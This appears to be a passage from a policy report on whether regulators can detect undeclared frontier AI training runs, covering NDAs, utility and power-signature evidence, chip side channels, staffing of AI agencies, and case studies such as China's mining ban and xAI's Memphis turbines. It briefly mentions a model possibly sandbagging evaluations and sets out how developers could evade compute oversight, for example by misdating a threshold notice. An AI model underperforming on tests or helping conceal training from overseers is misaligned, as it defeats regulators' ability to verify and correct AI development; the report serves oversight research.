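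Residents complain most about NDAs, but the agreements can also keep one part of government from informing another. In Arizona, Pima County officials were bound by an NDA covering Project Blue, Amazon's $3.6 billion plan for a site just outside Tucson. The city would have had to supply the site with water and power, but its leaders told NBC News that they had not been kept informed until late in the process. One member of the county's governing board did not know that the NDA applied to him until a spokesperson for the developer accused him of breaking it.

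Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in Louisiana forbid officials even to name the company involved, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026). State representative Danny McCormick learned of an Amazon data centre in his own parish only when the public did. He also hadn't known that other legislators from the area had signed NDAs.

A project can also have several names. In 2023 the development corporation of Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist, a shell company for Meta (Wisconsin Public Radio (WPR), *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals billion dollar data centers*). When the utility Alliant Energy asked the state to approve its power contract with Meta, it listed the customer as Degas LLC. Alliant's first public application blacked out the contract's length and the amount of power. A revised version gave them as ten years and up to 220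 MW, WPR reported. An analyst who tried to match the city's file with the utility's would have found two unfamiliar companies and, at first, no figure for the load.

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, says that utilities ask state commissions to keep their contracts with data centres confidential, which limits outside scrutiny. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that Wisconsin's commission refused to give an environmental law firm the Beaver Dam site's expected load, calling it a trade secret. In a California Energy Commission document, an applicant asks to keep confidential its data centre customers' identities, the capacity they have requested and when they will need it. In Kentucky, a power cooperative's publicly available records mentioned a new data centre that would need 2.2 GW by 2031 but did not name the company.

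The utilities reply that the regulators who need the information already have it. Alabama Power's *Data center agreements and redactions* points out that the state's utility commission and attorney general receive the complete contract, and that only the public copy is redacted. That is a good answer for a commission that sets electricity prices, but it doesn't help an AI agency that has only the public copy and doesn't know which contracts to ask for.

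NDAs may help a local office learn more about a data center, but they don't help an agency elsewhere, because the officials bound by them can't share what they learn. The detection chain therefore fails at its second step. Some officials, including Louisiana's economic development secretary, argue that NDAs leave the government better informed because companies will tell it more in confidence (Michigan Public, *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026).

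Most of the secrecy around a site for a frontier training run ends early enough for a regulator to prepare. The developer Applied Digital signed its first NDAs for a 300 MW site in Louisiana in December 2024, under code names such as Project Lightning. The state announced the project in May 2026, and the site will open in mid-2027 at the earliest, so a regulator who read the announcement would have at least a year to prepare. An NDA with a county also would not normally override a national agency's legal power to demand documents.

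Secrecy about the tenant is more serious because it may continue after the site opens. Banning NDAs, as Pennsylvania's governor did in August 2026 for data centre projects handled by agencies he oversees, would not necessarily solve this. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data centre without having signed an NDA. Its website has the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the full deal with the company. That is far more than most counties publish, but an official could read all of it without learning what the chips will compute.

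### Telling training from inference

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has useful logs. Heim and Pilz note that cloud companies already collect data on how heavily each customer uses the chips and how much network traffic the customer generates, so they know who is renting a great deal of computing power. To use these logs, a regulator would need the right to see them and someone who could interpret them, but no new technology.

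A regulator might also want to check the operator's list of jobs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors repeat some of the listed jobs on computers both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a large training run. The 100 MW site, with H100s running at 8-bit precision, would have about 154 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 35 million of them. The operator would therefore have to account for more than three-quarters of the total to rule out such a run. Rival countries would find it hard to arrange trusted computers, though a government and a company on its own soil might find it easier.

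The network layout can help too, because a large training run needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, while a much smaller group can answer a user's question. Scher and Thiergart describe a site where chips are in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a site could serve text to users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run, so an inspector who found this layout would have good evidence that the site was only for inference. A fast network would be much weaker evidence of training, because a site built for training can also serve users.

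Utilities may already have some useful evidence in their meter readings. According to Mughees and colleagues, a site that trains a model runs near full power for days or months, so its hourly consumption looks flat, like a factory's. Power use for inference varies with user demand, with daily and weekly peaks. Steady consumption at a large site through nights and weekends would therefore give an analyst a reason to ask about training, but it would be only a hint, because many sites do both kinds of work.

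Faster meters could pick up the regular swings described earlier. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference may use smaller groups of synchronised servers, which would make its swings smaller than training's. But batteries and other equipment at the site can smooth the swings before they reach the grid, and researchers have had little real data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) noted that no measurements from the newest generation of data centres were public.

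Engineers can trace some unusual power patterns to their source. While investigating a grid problem, the utility Dominion Energy found that an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in Northern Virginia came from a single campus, although several others shared the same substations. To identify training, an analyst would also need to know which patterns training produces at real sites and have recordings from many such sites for comparison.

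Measurements at the chip are more precise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did other work. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The step in which training updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognise.

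The experiment used one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, so it was far smaller than a frontier training run. A regulator would also need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence at the site. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied still needed years of research. They noted that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if they had the right to enter.

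## What happened when governments looked for large computing sites before?

There is no well-documented case of a government missing a frontier training run, so the closest evidence comes from other big computing sites. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and still hosts a lot of it. The US energy statistics agency tried to measure miners' electricity use in 2024 and gave up after about five weeks. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county gave it a permit for any of them.

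All of these sites were big enough to find, and people nearby knew about them. The chain broke at a different step each time.

| Case | What officials needed to know | Step that failed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou, China, 2017–2021 | Whether a "supercomputing" project was a cryptocurrency mine | Passing on the record | The city's most powerful official backed the project |
| US survey of miners, 2024 | How much electricity the miners used | Making a record | The agency skipped the normal procedure, and miners sued |
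| xAI in Memphis, 2024–2025 | Whether the turbines needed permits | Interpretation, and so action | The county thought the law exempted them |

### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, trillions of times a second, until one finds a number that earns new coins. The usual measure of mining is the hashrate, the number of guesses per second. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimate each country's share of the world's hashrate using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines and split the rewards.

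Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that China's share of global Bitcoin mining was falling well before the government banned mining in June 2021, from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The estimate dropped to zero in July, after the ban, but rose to 21.11% for September 2021 to January 2022, second only to the United States at 37.84%.

The map's figure of zero for bitcoin mining in China was probably never true. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports Cambridge's explanation that miners hid behind overseas proxies until they thought it was safe to stop. A proxy is a server that passes on someone else's traffic, so a machine in Sichuan can appear to be in another country. An official who trusted the map that summer would have concluded that the ban had worked completely. The map would also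 have overstated mining in the countries where the proxies were, because it would have counted the hidden Chinese machines there. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) used data to the end of August to rank the United States first, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia.

Bitcoin mining in China is still large more than four years after the ban. HedgewithCrypto's *China Quietly Reclaims Its Place in Global Bitcoin Mining* cites an estimate from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, that China had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining in late October 2025, or 145 million trillion guesses a second. Particle.news' *China Quietly Reclaims No. 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining Despite 2021 Ban* reports that another data firm, CryptoQuant, put the share at 15–20%. If the machines use 25 joules per trillion guesses, roughly typical of recent models, the lower estimate implies a power draw of about 3.6 GW, equal to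 that of 36 sites of 100 MW each.

Some of the miners may be stealing electricity or running machines in small groups, but power companies could hardly overlook a load of several gigawatts. Its size suggests that many local officials and power suppliers know about the mining and leave it alone. Although China's national ban on mining is still in force, Particle.news mentions softer enforcement, along with surplus electricity in Xinjiang and Sichuan and data centres that would otherwise stand empty.

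### The Fuzhou case

The best-documented example of local help comes from Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province (the better-known Fuzhou is the capital of Fujian). Xiao Yi was the city's Communist Party secretary from 2015 to May 2021. A party secretary is effectively the chief of a city and can have more power than its mayor (The Block, 2021).

In 2017 Xiao led officials to Germany to arrange a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer computing service center". TechNode (2021) reported that the parties were a Fuzhou high-tech zone, the German company Genesis Mining and a local firm. The project turned out to be a large cryptocurrency mine.

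Xiao presented the local firm as a model of the city's digital economy. State television reported in January 2023, in a programme summarised by the South China Morning Post, that Xiao had helped the firm pose as a big-data and cloud-computing business and told it to "put up a performance". Officials also disguised its electricity use in the city's statistics.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court sentenced Xiao to life in prison on 22 August 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. Caixin Global (2023) reported that he had taken or arranged to take more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes. The court's statement, which ChainCatcher published in translation, says that from 2017 to 2021 he gave mining companies subsidies, funding support and help with their power supply. The statement lists this help separately from the bribes, so he may have backed the mine partly because he wanted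 a technology success for his city.

Someone in Fuzhou must have known how much electricity the mine used, because the city was helping to arrange the steady supply its machines needed. But local officials altered the figures before they reached Beijing, and correcting them would have meant defying the party secretary. An analyst in Beijing who compared Fuzhou's industries with its electricity use would have worked from the altered figures. More analysts would not have helped unless some of them had another source, such as the grid company's own meter readings or an unannounced visit.

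Xiao's business relationships seem to have exposed him. The Block traces his downfall to his connection with Lin Qingxing, a businessman who went with him to Germany and whom police later arrested. From 2018 the two companies in the deal were also in court over about half a million pieces of mining equipment, worth perhaps $200 million. An attentive official would have learned more about the "supercomputing" project from that dispute than from the city's statistics.

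The Fuzhou case is weak evidence about how well a ban works, because Xiao gave nearly all of his help before the ban of June 2021. The government already disliked cryptocurrency, and the court held that he had violated national regulations, but he wasn't hiding a mine from inspectors sent to enforce the ban.

Mining machines work independently and need only an ordinary internet connection, so an owner can spread them over many warehouses or move them to another province. Training is harder to hide this way because its chips need very fast connections to each other.

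AI training may be easier to disguise than Bitcoin mining. Most Bitcoin mining machines can do nothing but mine, so an inspector who opened a cabinet in Fuzhou could have seen that the firm was not a cloud business. Finding AI chips would not have shown this, since real cloud businesses use them too. Researchers also know the world total for mining from the Bitcoin network's public hashrate, so they can look for machines that are unaccounted for, whereas nobody publishes a total for AI training.

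### The US survey of cryptocurrency miners

The US government started with much less information. In late January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, launched a mandatory emergency survey of electricity use by 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. According to the Sierra Club (2024), the EIA wanted to help grid operators plan for a fast-growing load that nobody had measured properly.

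A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey, invite comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The law lets an agency move faster if the delay would harm the public. The office had given the EIA emergency permission on that basis.

Riot Platforms, a large Bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued the EIA over the survey on 22 February. They complained of "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and invasive data collection (Baker McKenzie, 2024), and accused the agency of bowing to political influence (Rowe, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, 2024). On 23 February a federal court in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance argued in *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep’t of Energy’s Unlawful Demand* (2024) that the EIA had failed to show how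 skipping the normal process would prevent harm. On 1 March the government settled and agreed to withdraw the survey (Fortune, 2024).

Here the detection chain failed at the first step, because the EIA never obtained all the records it wanted. The miners needed only a good argument about procedure and a court willing to act within a day, so they didn't have to falsify anything or win over a local official.

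The case does not show that the US government lacks the right to ask, because the court issued only a short emergency order, never reached a final judgment, and the objection concerned the EIA's haste. The agency was also collecting statistics, not looking for lawbreakers. A law that ordered developers to report training runs would put a regulator in a much stronger position. But the case shows the risk for an agency that expects to improvise. The normal procedure for a new survey includes 60 days for comments, and a large enough site could finish a training run in that time.

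### The EIA's data centre surveys since 2024

The EIA made a more cautious attempt on 25 March 2026, when it announced three pilot studies of data centres, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in these areas (EIA, 2026) and planned to ask them about electricity, cooling, servers and the sites themselves. Each company would report on at least one data centre, so a company with ten sites in Texas could leave out nine.

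Companies could also refuse to answer. The EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it ran the pilots under an existing general approval that requires answers to be voluntary. In the same correspondence, its administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that the agency planned a mandatory survey through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). According to Kearney, Abbey told reporters that the early surveys would build up a "patchwork quilt" of information before a main survey.

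The EIA proposed that main survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. It would go to every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the agency's estimates of 1,400 respondents and about $1.16 million a year in reporting costs. That is around $830 and nine hours of work per respondent, so cost is a poor reason to oppose the survey. The comment period runs until 26 January 2027, and the Office of Management and Budget then has to approve the form. The notice does not state whether companies would have to answer.

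Congress and the energy regulators are also seeking more data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bipartisan affordability and jobs bill that would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which electricity companies already fill in every year. The information would therefore not depend on the data centres' own answers. The article also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers using 50 MW or more to a register of large loads.

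An AI regulator could use such a register as a list of sites to ask about. The 1 MW cut-off in the EIA's own survey is low enough to include any single site that could train a frontier model. But each survey will cover the previous year, so a training run that begins in January 2027 would not appear in the data until 2028, as part of one site's annual electricity use.

The AI regulator might not be able to see that entry. The EIA intends to publish only totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law allows the answers to be used only for statistics, so the EIA could not give one company's form to an enforcement agency. This restriction is sensible because companies answer more honestly when their answers cannot be used against them. But it means the EIA could learn about a large computing site through the survey and still be unable to tell the AI regulator.

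### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In March 2024, xAI chose an empty factory in Memphis for its Colossus data centre. It soon began to install gas turbines because it wanted more electricity than the local utility could deliver in time. The turbines were outdoors, and campaigners sent evidence of them to the responsible office.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted the turbines from satellite images. It later took thermal images to show which turbines were hot and therefore running. The table uses the satellite counts from the center's appeal against the county's decisions, as reproduced in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated collection of the case documents.

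| Date | Turbines on site | Combined capacity | Turbines with a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 16 | 106 MW | 0 |
| 24 November 2024 | 27 | 413 MW | 0 |
| 26 February 2025 | 34 | More than 420 MW | 0 |
| 1 July 2025 | 26 | 387 MW | 0 |

The number of turbines peaked at 35, according to the appeal. On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, approved 15. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that thermal images from the day before showed 24 on the site, slightly fewer than the satellite count. By either count, the permit left out at least nine turbines.

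This was a serious gap for anyone trying to estimate the data centre's size. Until July 2025, an AI agency searching the county's permit files would have found no turbines. The permit covered 15 turbines of the same model, with a capacity of about 16.5 MW each, or 248 MW in total. FAS's figures for Colossus imply 1.5 kW per chip, so the permitted turbines could power about 165,000 chips. The turbines on the site the day before the permit was issued could have powered about 258,000. Neither figure is the site's true size, since some turbines were probably spare and xAI also drew power from the grid, but the images showed much better how fast the site was growing.

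The health department knew about the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center and local groups had written to its director in August 2024 and again in April 2025 to demand enforcement. In a letter on the day it issued the permit, the department argued that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines", a category meant for movable machinery, and so needed no local permit. The appellants objected that the federal definition excludes engines covered by certain emission standards, and that the department had left out this exclusion when quoting the definition. They also pointed out that under the department's reading, xAI could install more turbines without telling the department.

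The department said xAI had met all applicable federal, state and local environmental rules, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI welcomed the permit and promised its pollution controls would make the site the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country. On 15 December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. It accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone, so it did not decide whether they had needed permits.

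A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule that rejected the county's reading, writing that exempting such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, describes this as a restatement of decades-old EPA policy. But according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, guidance from the EPA's regional office had long been more lenient on turbines that stayed less than a year. If that is right, the county had some basis for its mistake.

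### The same argument in Mississippi

xAI repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. This time it told the regulator first. In July 2025 it informed Mississippi's environmental department of its plans, and its consultants then emailed updates as the machines arrived. By December there were 27.

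Mississippi's regulator had told the company that the turbines would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. It held this view after the EPA issued its new rule. Nearly two weeks after the rule came out, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. The EPA declined to answer questions from Floodlight, referring it to local authorities. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines.

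The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April over the original 27 turbines at its Southaven site. The Justice Department, the state's governor and a Pentagon official all asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By June the site had 57 turbines.

*DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the case but allowed it to take part. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that xAI had relied on the state regulator's opinion. The judge agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its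 position, but she did not consider the court bound by it. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Outsiders cannot easily tell why both regulators were so accommodating. They may have believed their reading of the rules, which the older guidance makes plausible. But they were also dealing with a multibillion-dollar investment that local leaders wanted, and local banking regulators have been lenient in similar situations. According to the appeal, the Memphis department required stricter pollution controls in its draft permit for comparable turbines at a public power plant, which makes a purely technical explanation less convincing.

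The same thing could happen with a compute threshold if an AI agency accepted a developer's argument that a training run fell outside the rules. In Mississippi, a company got this kind of agreement in advance and relied on it to build for more than a year before a court disagreed.

But unpermitted turbines are easier to detect than a hidden training run. xAI boasted about Colossus, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, so nobody had to infer from the turbines that xAI was training models. Turbines are also hot, loud and easy to photograph, so neighbours and campaigners could collect evidence of them without entering the site. They could not collect evidence of training compute that way.

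Those neighbours could also sue, because the Clean Air Act lets private groups take a polluter to court when regulators do nothing. Without that right, the Mississippi regulator's opinion would probably have settled the matter. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. If the attorney general accepted a developer's argument that a training run fell outside the law, outsiders who disagreed could not bring the case themselves.

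## Do regulators have people who can interpret the evidence?

Governments have hired some very good AI experts, but mostly to test finished models. Recognising a training run from a power connection or a cluster's logs takes different skills. None of the main AI agencies in the US, the EU or the UK has publicly described a team that looks for training runs that developers haven't declared.

### What the work involves

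Interpreting the evidence covers at least five tasks, and someone who is good at one may be no help with another.

| Task | What the analyst has to decide | Background needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating compute from chips and power | How much training a site could do in a given time | Chip hardware, data centre power and cooling |
| Checking a developer's calculation | Whether the total fits the model, the data and the chips | Experience of training large models |
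| Reading training logs | Which jobs belonged to the same run | Experience of running large computing clusters |
| Inspecting a site | Whether the chips and network match the operator's description | Network and electrical engineering |
| Evaluating a model | What the model can do and how dangerous that is | Machine learning, plus fields such as biology or computer security |

The expertise for the first task is the easiest to find. Epoch AI's analysts do it from public sources, and an engineer who has built data centres could learn it without having trained a model.

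Checking a calculation is harder, because a figure reported honestly can look wrong. Suppose a developer reports training a model with 300 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the standard rule, that took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. But the regulator also learns that the developer used 50,000 H100s on the model for 40 days. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, those chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

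The developer may have trained the model in the 16-bit format, which halves the chips' peak speed and brings the second estimate down to 6.9 × 10^25, close to the reported figure. Or the extra computing may have been reinforcement learning, which the developer left out of its figure but California's law counts. An engineer who has trained large models would know to ask about both. A lawyer working alone might wrongly accept the reported figure or wrongly accuse the developer of lying.

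Analysts can also misread logs, because a long training run rarely appears as a single job. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, most of them unexpected. Engineers restart an interrupted run from its last saved copy, and an analyst who didn't know this could mistake one large run for hundreds of smaller jobs.

Government AI institutes do more model evaluation than anything else, but evaluation comes late for noticing a training run. Even then, testers may not learn much. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, writes that outside evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. When METR, an independent testing organisation, evaluated OpenAI's o3, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose. The EU can demand deeper access, but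 it needs people who can use it.

### How the SEC missed Bernard Madoff

The best-documented case of officials receiving good evidence and failing to understand it is Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest Ponzi scheme on record. Madoff claimed to trade shares and options for his clients, but he paid earlier clients with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008.

In 2009 H. David Kotz, inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. Its staff had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades were real.

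The most detailed complaint came in 2005 from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, who listed about thirty warning signs. One concerned the stock-index options that Madoff said he used to protect his clients' shares. The whole market did not have enough of these options to cover the money he managed. Someone who knew the options market could have checked this quickly with simple arithmetic. According to Kotz, the investigators did not understand this kind of trading well enough to see that Madoff had no logical explanation for his returns.

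An earlier examination, run from Washington, had a team made up entirely of lawyers. One of them told Kotz that their experience was mainly in general litigation. The team focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, which the official in charge described as its area of expertise. An AI agency staffed by model testers might make the same mistake and test only the models it knows about.

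SEC staff also came close to proving the fraud. In 2005 examiners in New York asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said it had cleared for him. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the examiners did not follow up. In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of US share holdings. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to call the company and expose him within days.

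Two SEC offices even examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told one about the other.

Kotz found no evidence that staff had gone easy on Madoff because of personal or financial ties, so a lack of expertise explains this case better than corruption does. Madoff's reputation as a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange probably also helped him. The SEC had about 3,500 employees at the time, so having a large staff doesn't ensure that the right person will read a particular file.

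The EU's AI Office could receive a complaint like Markopolos's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with AI companies can report violations. If one of them reported that a company's compute figures were inconsistent, someone at the office would have to follow the arithmetic. The office would also have much less time than the SEC, which had sixteen years to catch Madoff, because a training run may be over in three months.

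### Budgets and staff

The US government's main technical office for advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had a longer name, abbreviated to CAISSI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

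IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The estimate is rough, and it comes from an organisation arguing for more funding. It assumes the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. But FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, giving a similar figure of "closer to $100 million a year".

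IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 42 people if the center spent nothing on computing time for its tests. Without the loan, it could pay for only 28.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the AI Security Institute. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, puts total commitments since the institutes began at $30 million for the American one and over $330 million for the British one, with Canada and Singapore also ahead of the United States. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the British institute had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. But the institute had no AI law to enforce, so it could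 test only what companies let it test.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but fewer people to work on frontier models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which should help them read logs but is less useful for estimating how much training a gigawatt site can do.

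A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together had 71 people in August 2026 and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to around 111 if all were filled. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph writes. The real gap is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the AI Act. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, but they are advisers with other jobs.

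California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long examined computer security at banks. Neither state's AI law sets a minimum number of technical staff. For now, the lack of engineers may not matter much for detecting training runs, because companies don't have to report compute figures that an engineer could check.

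### Pay, hiring and turnover

Most US federal employees cannot earn more than $195,200 a year, and the limit for top executives is $250,600. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000, according to Salvador and colleagues. An engineer earning the median who joined the government at the ordinary limit would lose more than 60% of their pay. They might also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which is expensive shortly before a stock market listing.

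The EU pays less. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay little tax. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service salaries, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025.

Some experts accept the lower pay because they want to do the work. CAISI has hired people from frontier AI companies, and the AI Office recruited one from Google. But the pay gap probably makes it harder to hire people who can read logs than people who can test models. People can learn to test models at a university or a nonprofit, while almost everyone who has run a frontier-scale cluster works for a developer or a cloud provider.

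Hiring for the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the Commission wants a balance of nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer reported that the job was still vacant in September 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

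US agencies can skip many of the usual hiring procedures for AI specialists, so their bigger problem is finding willing candidates. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the people who test models could easily earn more in industry. Analysts who use intelligence on foreign AI projects or chip smuggling also need a security clearance, which can take many months. An agency that starts recruiting when it notices a suspicious site may not have its new analyst until the training run is over.

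CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics worry about how such moves affect the center's independence. In an office with money for a few dozen people, three departures can also remove most of the staff's knowledge about a particular developer or data centre.

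### Who would look for an undeclared run?

IFP's list of what CAISI should do with $84 million includes building tests, running them on new models, setting standards and following AI progress abroad. A fully funded center would also help intelligence agencies decide what to learn about foreign AI projects. The list does not include searching for undeclared training in the United States, which is understandable, since no federal law requires anyone to declare it.

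The nearest American equivalents are the BIS agents who investigate chip smuggling. They are used to companies that hide things and know how to follow a shipment through several resellers. But they look for chips that go to the wrong country or customer, so they would have no reason to open a case on an American developer training a model on chips it bought legally.

The EU imposes a duty to declare, and the AI Office has begun using its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was quick for a new regulator, but the requests went to companies it already knew as providers of general-purpose models.

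The AI Office may at present be unable even to check those companies' figures. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A New York Times investigation found that the EU was still building the technical knowledge it needed for enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An intelligence service could be secretly searching for undeclared training runs, but its findings would still have to reach the AI Office.

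### Is a small team enough?

A small team could be enough to supervise known companies, since only around a dozen own enough computing power to train a frontier model. If all 36 people in the EU's safety unit worked on twelve developers, there would be three people for each. Three experienced engineers with access to a company's logs could probably check its compute figures several times a year, though they would have less time to evaluate its models.

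The number of analysts a regulator needs to find an undeclared training run depends on how many data centres could host it. Suppose a country has 400 data centres large enough for frontier training, and one of them hosts an undeclared run. Analysts screen all 400 using electricity and permit records, flag the right one, and wrongly flag a tenth of the others, which leaves about 41 sites to investigate. If each site takes one analyst three weeks, investigating them all would take one person 123 weeks. To finish before a 13-week run ended, the agency would need about ten analysts.

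These figures are invented, and better records or AI tools could reduce the work a lot. But a team of ten would be affordable. At $350,000 per person, it would cost $3.5 million a year, about 4% of what IFP thinks CAISI needs. A shortage of money can explain why the center tests fewer models than it should, but it explains less well why nobody there looks for undeclared training. A larger budget would probably pay for more model testing unless someone also gave the center the job of looking for undeclared training.

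## How far does a regulator depend on what firms tell it?

A regulator can measure a data centre without the developer's help, but it depends on the firm's own reports for most of what happens inside. Evidence from other industries suggests that such reports are much more accurate when someone outside the firm's control can contradict them, and few people can yet do that for frontier AI.

### Facts that only the developer holds

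| Fact | What outsiders can see | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how many chips a site has and how much power it draws | The chip-hours and utilisation of every job |
| Start date | When a site begins to draw power | When the run began and when it passed a threshold |
| Purpose of a cluster | The chips, the network and perhaps the pattern of power use | Which jobs are training and which serve customers |
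| Models used only inside the company | Almost nothing | What they can do, and since when staff have used them |
| Incidents | The damage, if the victim notices it | Which model caused it, and how |

A cloud provider may also have some of this information, but a developer that uses its own data centres may be the only one that has it.

The date on which a training run passes the compute threshold can decide whether a developer's notice to the European Commission is on time. Suppose a run passes 10^25 FLOP on 3 March. The developer would have to notify the Commission by 17 March, even if it had not foreseen passing the threshold. If it sends the notice on 25 March and gives the date as 12 March, the notice will appear to be on time, and no permit or electricity bill would show the error.

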